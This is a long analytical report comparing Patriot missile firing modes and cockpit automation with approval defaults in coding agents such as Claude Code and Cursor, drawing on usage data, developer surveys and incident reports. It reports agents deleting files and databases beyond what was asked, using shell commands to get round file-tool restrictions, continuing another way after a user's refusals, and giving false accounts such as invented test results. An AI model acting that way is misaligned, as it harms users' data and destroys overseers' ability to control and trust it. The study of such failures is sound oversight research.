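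The second explanation is that keeping a default usually takes no effort. If so, a Patriot's default firing mode should tend to persist, because an operator who disagrees with it has to persuade superiors, while a default setting that developers can change with a key combination should influence them much less. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no relation between ease and the size of the default effect, but few of the studies they reviewed had varied how hard it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, the effort required can vary widely. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

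Keeping a default usually takes less effort than changing it, but a default that asks for approval takes effort every day. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day at five seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them, while turning them off takes a few seconds. Effort should therefore lead people to abandon a default that prompts them and keep one that acts automatically. Effort explains much less about the Army's shift to automatic mode, because real engagements were so rare that pressing a button for each one was hardly a burden. The stronger motive was fear of firing too late.

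The remaining explanation is that the default becomes the reference point, so people see any alternative in terms of what they would lose. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues tested this with light bulbs in *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011). Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and installed either cheap incandescent bulbs or efficient fluorescent ones, and that they could switch for free. Before choosing, they wrote down their thoughts about the decision. Among the 190 people analyzed, 44% of those who started with incandescent bulbs kept them, while 20% of those who started with fluorescent bulbs switched to incandescent.

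Participants tended to think of the installed bulb's advantages earlier and to list more of them. Statistically, this difference accounted for the default's effect. Their answers about effort or about what the contractor seemed to want did not predict their choices. However, effort had little chance to matter because switching was free, and people may not know that they have taken a default as advice. In another experiment, changing the order in which participants considered the two bulbs could weaken the default effect.

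An officer who inherits automatic mode might likewise think first of the missile that could get through while someone waits for consent, and one who inherits semi-automatic mode might think first of the friendly aircraft that automatic fire could hit. Both risks are real, but the one that comes to mind first would carry more weight. If the light bulb result applies here, a commander could counter this effect with little effort by having staff list the reasons for the other mode before they review the current one. Developers used to approving each action would probably also see auto mode as a loss of control, while new users who start in auto mode would see prompts as a loss of speed.

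In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, White, Jiang and Albarracín (*The Limits of Defaults*, 2021) found that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that committed people to an action. Patriot units choose their firing mode before an attack, when they may have time to think, so the finding is more relevant to the seconds after a track appears. In automatic mode, the system fires if the operator does nothing, so a rushed operator may be more likely to let it fire. However, none of the experiments studied people supervising a machine.

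### What pilots approve

Under management by consent, a person can catch a bad proposal only by noticing that something is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots could do this. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction itself had incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

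The pilots often missed the conflict and so did not stop the proposed action, especially when short of time. They did particularly badly when the automation had misapplied the instruction, and were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. The agent that tried to delete shared branches after a vague request to clean up was also doing more than its user probably expected. A developer thinking only of local branches could easily approve that command because it would look like the expected one.

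Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (2001) explains how these problems combine in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments regularly. They look at the indications that should confirm what they expect, so they miss changes elsewhere. On some aircraft, for example, choosing a different runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, and pilots who do not expect this often fail to check for it.

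People can also miss necessary information when it is on the screen. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A permission prompt that contains a long shell command may have the same weakness, because the developer has to pick out the dangerous part from a string of harmless options and file names.

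All of Olson and Sarter's pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught fewer bad proposals under management by exception. The targeting experiment described earlier did not test whether pilots noticed wrong targets either. A proper comparison would give the same bad proposals to two groups, one under each setting, and record how many each group noticed and how many went through.

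Those numbers can differ. Suppose a computer makes 100 bad proposals. The operator recognizes 40 as bad, wrongly accepts 40 and cannot make up their mind about the other 20 in time:

| Rule | Bad proposals recognized | Bad proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Exception: the system acts unless stopped | 40 | 60 |
| Consent: the system waits for a yes | 40 | 40 |
| Consent, but the operator approves when unsure | 40 | 60 |

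In this example, requiring consent prevents 20 bad actions without improving detection, because the system does nothing while the operator hesitates. Semi-automatic mode would have helped in the F/A-18 case for the same reason. But the benefit disappears if operators habitually approve whatever they have not recognized as bad.

The same hesitation also holds back good proposals. If an operator cannot decide in time about 20 of 100 real missiles, a system that needs consent to fire lets all 20 through. An AI agent that waits while a developer thinks about 20 harmless commands just finishes later.

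Pilots seem to recognize this trade-off. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical. Olson and Sarter's pilots were also worst at catching bad proposals under time pressure. The shift makes sense if consent slows pilots down without improving their judgment, but exception doesn't make them better at noticing errors either, and it removes the pause in which they might notice them. The automation had surprised 78% of the surveyed pilots at some point.

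### Errors caused by the wrong mode

Aviation researchers studied mode errors years before the Patriot shootdowns. Olson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg, France, in 1992. The crew tried to program a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode and treated the entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Like the order to ready the launchers in the F/A-18 case, the entry would have been reasonable in the mode the crew thought was active.

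In 1994, a copilot approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode that makes an aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land, while the autopilot used a different control surface to raise the nose. They did not understand why the aircraft was resisting them, and on that model they could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but operators also need to know which mode is causing a problem and how to leave that mode.

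Olson gives two common causes of mode errors. The display may not draw pilots' attention to the current mode, and the software may change modes without a command from them. Better training on how each mode works would not fully solve either problem, because a pilot can know all the modes and still be wrong about which one is active.

After repeated blocks in auto mode, Claude Code also returns to prompting without a direct command. This change is fairly safe, since a developer who misses it will find the agent waiting. An unnoticed change in the other direction would be much worse, because the developer would expect a prompt that never came. Designers can reduce the danger by letting software switch to a stricter mode on its own but requiring a person to confirm any switch to a looser one. For Patriot, even a switch to a stricter mode is risky, because a crew that believed the system was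 in automatic mode could wait for a launch that would not happen without its consent.

### Habituation to warnings and permission requests

Habituation is a decline in response to something that keeps recurring. A habituated user may not read a message at all, whereas a person showing automation bias may read a recommendation carefully and still believe it too readily.

Researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of Android phones which found that users gave permission requests limited attention and had a limited understanding of them. Research on browser warnings and security dialogs has found that their presentation changes how people respond, and that seeing them repeatedly can make people less attentive. Redesigning a warning can therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as people get used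 to the new design.

A warning works only if the user notices the dangerous request, understands it and refuses it, and the losses at each step multiply. Suppose half of users notice a dangerous request, half of those understand it, and 80% of those who understand it refuse. The warning then stops only 20% of dangerous requests (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). A redesign that made everyone notice would double this to 40%, but the other 60% would still succeed, mostly because users did not understand them. A test that measures only where people look could make such a redesign seem much more effective than it is.

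Findings on browser warnings may not apply directly to agents. A browser warning usually appears because the software has detected a sign of danger, while a permission request appears whenever a program seeks a certain kind of access, even if nothing is suspicious. Agent prompts are closer to permission requests but harder to judge. Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent chooses its commands as it works, so a developer has to consider both what a command will do and whether it fits the task.

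Agent prompts can also be far more frequent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent was working. They write that one request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". This is their description of the problem, not a measurement of how often people read the prompts.

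Reducing the number of prompts should help if dangerous requests still trigger them. If one request in 100 is dangerous and the software stops prompting for 95 harmless ones, the developer sees five prompts, one of which deserves a refusal, so reading each prompt is much more worthwhile. But the software has to identify the 95 harmless requests correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that each click on "always allow" expands what an agent may do, and that the products offer no systematic way to shrink those permissions again. An allow rule can therefore reduce habituation but also remove the prompt for the dangerous request.

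The danger of habituation also depends on the default. A developer who is tired of prompts clicks yes, and the action runs. A Patriot crew that has stopped reacting to false missile tracks could let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, or fail to stop a mistaken shot in automatic mode.

### One choice and hundreds of approvals

Most experiments on defaults record a single decision. That may be a fair model of the day a developer installs an agent, but a default that keeps prompting users gives them a new reason to switch with every interruption. If 1% of the remaining users switched to a more automatic mode each working day and none switched back, half would have switched after 69 working days. An experiment that lasted one afternoon would show almost everyone keeping the default.

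An experiment on mode choice doesn't measure how well people supervise afterward. Two developers may both keep the default that prompts them for approval, but one reads every command while the other approves them all by reflex. They would look the same in a count of settings. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that comes closer to daily use. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

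## Usage records and incident reports from coding agents

Claude Code's usage records cover months of choices by people doing their own work. Public incident reports add cases in which an agent destroyed something its user needed. The records clearly show that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but it is much less clear whether they would still notice a dangerous action.

### Auto-approval and interruptions as users gain experience

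The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

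Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

Both trends are based on all interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The sample is large but covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so nobody in this group had used their account for more than five months. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five sessions a day, so the most experienced users were also extremely heavy users. "New" refers to the account, and some new accounts probably belonged to people who had used coding agents before, which may be why a fifth of new users' sessions already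 ran without approvals.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for Patriot, users move from management by consent to management by exception as they gain experience.

The change of setting could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if it had a very large effect. If a fifth of new users' turns and two-fifths of experienced users' turns ran on auto-approval, and each setting had a fixed interruption rate, the rates would have to be 1% with prompts and 21% without them. Experienced users probably also interrupted more often within each setting, perhaps because they knew better when to step in or, as Anthropic suggests, because they took on harder tasks.

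Users seem to have interrupted mostly for reasons other than preventing damage. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, the largest group. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. A developer who interrupts for these reasons is at least watching, but may still miss a dangerous command or notice it too late.

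### Four explanations for the rise

Anthropic favors earned trust as the explanation because the rise is gradual, but an average can rise smoothly even when individuals change abruptly. If some users switched at their 30th session and others at their 300th, the curve would look just as smooth. Trust can also grow faster than the evidence for it, as the Army's trust in Patriot did after 1991.

Fatigue would produce the same curve, since the number of prompts a user has answered also grows with every session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The rise in interruptions is evidence against tired users no longer paying attention, but a developer can be tired of prompts and still watch the screen. An experiment could separate fatigue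 from trust by giving some new users far fewer prompts for the same work. These users should switch to auto-approval later than others if fatigue is the main cause, and at about the same time if trust is.

Better models are a third possible explanation, because a user's 750th session comes later than the first and often uses a newer model. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, it can be sensible to check it less. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

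Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain the growing independence of its agent, Claude Code, because turn lengths rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate Claude Code records, likewise found that sessions were very short on average but that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. These figures measure how long agents work and are only indirect evidence about approvals. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the longest turns became shorter in early 2026 and then rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so new models may matter more than the earlier smooth rise suggests.

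The curve could rise without anybody changing their habits, if careful users leave or use the agent less. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 20% of the first group and 7.5% of the second reach 750 sessions, 40 auto-approvers and 60 careful users remain, so the auto-approvers' share doubles from 20% to 40%. It is plausible that more auto-approvers would reach 750 sessions, because a developer who doesn't have to answer prompts can fit more sessions into a day.

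The arrival of new users could have a similar effect. Only people who signed up early could have reached 750 sessions by February, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the people who joined later were more cautious, they lowered the figure for new users and made the rise look steeper. Anthropic offers the changing mix of users as one reason the longest turns became shorter.

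The published curve averages over whoever had reached each number of sessions, so it cannot show how much of the rise comes from changed habits. That would require following the same people over time. A later study by Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two per person, which is too few to trace how individuals change.

Few users reach 750 sessions in five months, so part of the rise is probably due to careful users dropping out. Trust, fatigue and better models would all push the remaining users toward more autonomy, and the published figures don't distinguish their effects. The default also shaped the curve, because Claude Code started everyone with approval prompts, and users who already preferred more autonomy could only show it by discovering the setting and changing it.

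### Approved commands and rejected plans

In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It reported 97% in August 2026 and took this later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is not enough to show that developers approve requests without reading them, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful reviewer should approve. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two developers each approve 97% of requests. One reads all 1,000 and refuses the 10 dangerous ones, plus 20 others for ordinary reasons. The other pays no attention and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

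Nobody knows what share of real requests should be refused, but it is probably small. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and users would have wanted many of those, such as an email to a customer. These agents did more varied work than Claude Code, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means that refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Either better proposals or less attention from users could explain this. The spread of allow rules is slight evidence for less attention. As users save rules for routine commands, unusual ones should make up a larger share of the remaining prompts, and careful reviewers should refuse a larger share of those prompts. But Anthropic does not say which users or months either figure covers, so the two may not be comparable.

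Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. The 97% approval rate for those requests therefore cannot be explained simply by users accepting whatever the agent proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives when changing course is still easy. A permission prompt often contains a shell command, interrupts work and may be the fiftieth that day, so habituation is likely to affect responses to prompts much more than responses to plans.

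Users would still reject plans somewhat more often than commands even if they read both with equal care. A user may reject a sensible plan to change one detail, whereas a command usually carries out an approach the user has already accepted. People who ask for plans may also be more particular than those who don't. To find out how many dangerous commands people approve, researchers have to plant some. When Anthropic did this with paid testers, the testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands.

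### Allow rules and bypass mode

The approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt, and many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing every command that begins with the name of an interpreter, such as "python". An interpreter will run any program the agent writes, including one that deletes files, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one if the percentages are of all active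 users, and about half did if they are only of users with rules.

The growth is partly because a rule stays in place until somebody removes it, so the share of users with at least one tends to rise even if nobody becomes less careful. The share who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, 62%, also tends to rise over time, because it includes users who clicked once, months earlier.

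A better measure of current behavior is the share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, which is 25%. This figure still gives heavy users extra weight. If a tenth of users always used bypass mode and averaged three times as many sessions per person as other users, they alone would account for 25% of sessions. Some of these sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

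Prompts were still the default, so the people who started in bypass mode had chosen to turn them off. Switching to automated review would give these people a check they lack, but it would take a working check away from developers who read every prompt.

### Public reports of damaged files

Usage records seldom show whether an action did any harm, so *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses public complaints instead. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) The paper draws on 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 agents, with 97 about Claude Code and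 61 about OpenAI's Codex.

Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

User review played a part in 105 reports (36%). In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. Their reports are consistent with this, but the researchers did not measure how many prompts each user had seen before they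 stopped reviewing them.

Other causes were more common. Mistakes by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it in 218. In 77 cases, the agent could use a shell command to get around restrictions on its built-in file tools. A default that requires consent does not protect users if the approval prompt never appears. When Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's entire D: drive, a label called "SafeToAutoRun" let the command skip approval.

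Where the reports gave enough detail to tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but this was often too late to help, and 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss.

Auto-approval was involved in 80 of the reports, or 28% of the total, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similar percentages do not show that auto-approval adds hardly any risk, because they cover different products and periods, and some of the 80 reports may describe flaws that hurt nobody. Reporting habits could also distort the comparison. Users who turned off the prompts may be too embarrassed to complain, while users whose prompts failed to appear have an obvious bug to report. The 97 reports about Claude Code do not show that it is the most dangerous agent, since a popular product with a busy public bug tracker will attract more reports.

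### Which setting was active, and who chose it

Individual cases show how agents can cause damage under very different settings. In one 2025 case that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code was showing permission prompts, which was Anthropic's default setting. The agent repeatedly used a permanent delete command on configuration files, and the user approved it each time without reading the prompt. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor had switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

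*128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a case from the summer of 2026 that involved automated review. By the user's account, they asked the agent to fix a program that kept failing to build. The agent explained the problem and asked whether to go ahead, and the user agreed. To remove one leftover folder, the agent ran a Windows delete command with faulty quotation marks, which wiped most of the user's desktop and documents. The user later put the loss at 178 GB and had to reinstall Windows, but had backups.

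Cursor was in its Auto-review mode and, according to the user, ran the command without asking. A Cursor employee called this mode "the current default", so the company had probably chosen the setting, though the thread doesn't establish whether the user had ever changed it. Before learning which mode was active, the employee had recommended Auto-review as one way to keep such commands from running unattended. The user had approved the repair but never saw the command, so reviewing the agent's plan carefully would not have prevented the loss.

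PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that in April 2026 Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to its hosting provider. The agent had found an access token, a digital key that lets software use a service. According to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the company had not realized that the token allowed this kind of access. The token mattered more than the permissions in the agent's own settings. Like a careless allow rule, it had authorized the deletion in advance without anyone intending it. The company eventually recovered the data.

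The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog post and a weaker source, reports the most troubling case for automated review. In July 2026 Claude Code was clearing a cache for a project of the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, India. The variable that should have named the cache folder was empty, so the command began deleting everything it could reach, including files on the computer's Windows drives. The society lost about 15% of its archival records, including the only photographs of some sites.

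The agent then tried to stop the deletion, but a safety classifier blocked it twice. The user shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The two blocks suggest that auto mode was active. If so, the user had probably turned it on, because Anthropic did not make it the default until August. A reviewer might understandably miss a disguised deletion, but a person watching files disappear would be very unlikely to block the agent from stopping it. The blog's technical explanation may be wrong, because it blames safeguards that match patterns in a command's text, whereas Anthropic describes auto mode's reviewer as a model that evaluates what a command would do.

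Even an attentive user would have had little time to interrupt. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described another rapid loss, though its source was a Reddit post that is no longer online. Backups often made more difference than the permission setting. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) reports that the law professor William Baude lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

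### Evidence that a military inquiry would have

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown studied one event in depth and could test competing explanations against witness statements. Its published summary, however, leaves the firing mode unclear. Anyone can also calculate error rates for the war from public totals of flights and engagements.

Anthropic's usage records, by contrast, cover millions of interactions and include the permission setting, but they don't show what the user noticed or understood. Recording how long the user took to give each answer would help a little, although a slow answer may only mean that the user was away from the computer.

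Incident reports can describe what the user saw, but nobody knows how many similar losses went unreported or how many sessions under the same setting ended safely. The reports also often lack an independent investigator. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, another forum thread, Cursor's staff had to ask the user which product and run mode had been active. A military board would expect to establish such facts from records and several witnesses.

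Some accounts also rely on explanations from the agent that did the damage. The agent in the Cursor case supplied the explanation about faulty quotation marks, and the agent in the PocketOS case supplied some of the details. Such explanations can be wrong. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Logs would be better evidence, but they can be incomplete. In one report of a deleted home directory, the logs did not include the exact command. Similarly, the data recorders in one Patriot battalion reportedly failed to preserve a record of what happened in 2003.

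Public registers do not yet fill this gap. The OECD incident database's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss" but neither the later recovery nor Cursor's run mode. After the Mythic Society's loss, the project's director called for mandatory registers like those in aviation and medicine. A register would help with the question of defaults only if it recorded the permission setting and who had chosen it.

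Anthropic has come closest to connecting settings with harm. It had a model grade the damage in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, they don't show which setting had the higher rate of serious harm overall. If the systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm. Anthropic did not publish the totals needed to calculate the rates across all sessions.

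## What developers say about approving agent actions

Researchers who asked developers in 2026 about approving agent actions found that most wanted a say before an agent acts, but many approved requests without looking closely.

### Requiring approval and reading the request

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved in their work over the next few years. Three AI models sorted 1,535 written answers by the highest level of autonomy the developer accepted, and two researchers who recoded a sample largely agreed with the models' sorting. In 74% of the answers, developers accepted at most AI work that takes effect only after they approve it, which is management by consent. In another 10% they accepted AI that acts unless they veto it, and in 16% they accepted AI that acts with almost no human involvement.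 Developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, similarly reports that 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. But people who want approval prompts may not read them.

### From 583 submissions to 203

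In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the same developers both how they reviewed an agent's code and how they approved its actions. The team recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Respondents could receive $6.

The team kept only 203 of 583 submissions. It first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise invalid, including five that identified themselves as bots or language models. It then removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes, because pilot participants typically needed 24. Finally, it examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

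Screening kept 25% of the submissions from social media and referrals and 87% of those from Prolific. The time limit may have removed some honest people who answered quickly, and dishonest respondents who took long enough could still have passed. But the main estimates pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the screening probably did not produce them. The respondents were volunteers who already used agents, half of them daily, so their percentages cannot be generalized to all developers.

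### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to show whether the two groups differ, since the careful reviewers' odds of often approving actions this way could be anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher than the others'.

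Developers count toward the 61% if they are careless about just one of the seven types of action, and that habit may be harmless. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be reasonable. They also did not ask about allow rules, so some respondents may have seen prompts only for unusual actions. However, carelessness seems to be concentrated in certain developers. If developers had been careless about each type independently, even a 21% rate for every type would have meant that about 81% were careless about at least one (1 − 0.79⁷), well above the actual 64%.

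Code review cannot make up for a careless approval, because it covers only the code the agent wrote. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a broken login page. The agent opens a file of passwords, sends its contents to an outside service to test the connection, and then corrects one line of code. The reviewer will see the corrected line but no sign that the passwords have left the machine. Even when an action leaves a trace, the review comes after the damage. Approving an action is also harder than reviewing code, because the developer has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work.

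Sixty-three percent of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, the most common safeguard. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to check if they approved the wrong action.

Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of code changes, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the more dangerous types of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff may give developers something concrete to check before approving, but cautious people may be more likely to inspect diffs and to approve carefully. The evidence is thin either way. Only six of 76 such comparisons were statistically significant, and in one of those six, developers who consulted documentation, a seemingly careful habit, were more likely to approve actions carelessly.

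Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. How much autonomy an agent received depended far more on the developer (28% of the variation) than on the kind of work (2%), although Choudhuri and colleagues had found clear differences between kinds of work in what developers would accept. The kind of work may have mattered so little because many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, so a developer who picks a loose setting for writing tests will also have it when the agent works on a live database.

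### Developers who know about incidents

Almost three-quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code containing passwords. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

Knowing about incidents does not necessarily make developers careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the informed group's odds were still 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), but they had not measured how many prompts each person received. The cause could also run the other way, if careless approvals led to some of the incidents. Informed developers may also judge themselves more harshly, because knowing how an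 innocent-looking command can leak a password gives them a stricter idea of "close review".

Another possibility is that these developers watch the agent instead of relying on prompts. In the whole sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits the rise in interruptions in Anthropic's usage records. But they mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command.

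Developers also watch their agents only intermittently. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers at work and found that some left an agent running while they supervised another or did something unrelated. One mentioned watching YouTube. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Some had carefully restricted their agents beforehand, but others relied on the default controls. One used the default mode and had barely touched the configuration, so whoever chose that default also chose how closely the agent was supervised.

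### What developers can see and what they refuse

In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues published a study of permission decisions. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, using answer options drawn from the interviews. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or were unsure whether they had, answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Interviewees said they understood what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent decided when to ask permission, where their data went, or what instructions it gave its subagents. Among respondents, 74% checked the changes by hand and 67% read the agent's logs or displayed reasoning, but 42% sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because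 of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

Their willingness to approve depended on the type of access, its limits and its fit with the task:

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to approve | Read-only access | 98% |
| | Isolated or controlled environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited scope | 81% |
| Less likely to approve | Deleting files | 69% |
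| | A request that does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never approve | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Email or other personal information | 59% |
| | Administrator ("root") access | 56% |
| | Deletion | 23% |

Two of these preferences can conflict. For example, opening a password file is a read-only action that also accesses sensitive data. A developer who sees only that the command changes nothing may approve a request they would have refused if they had noticed the filename.

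A firm rule therefore helps only if the developer reads the request. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Even these answers probably overstate how carefully developers read. Asked a different question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the results depend heavily on the wording. Respondents came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about permissions may also be overrepresented.

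After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a developer could tell an agent not to read a password file, or not to do anything that needs the password. The first instruction would still let the agent look for the password elsewhere.

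### Repeated approval as a signal of preference

In the survey, 77% of developers checked more carefully when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. But a third had become less careful about requests over time, and 32% supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Some interviewees were also less careful under deadlines. One said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

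Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference. Suppose a developer approves 20 database commands in a row the night before a release. A tool that learns from those approvals may stop asking about database commands the following week, when the developer has time to review them and would want to.

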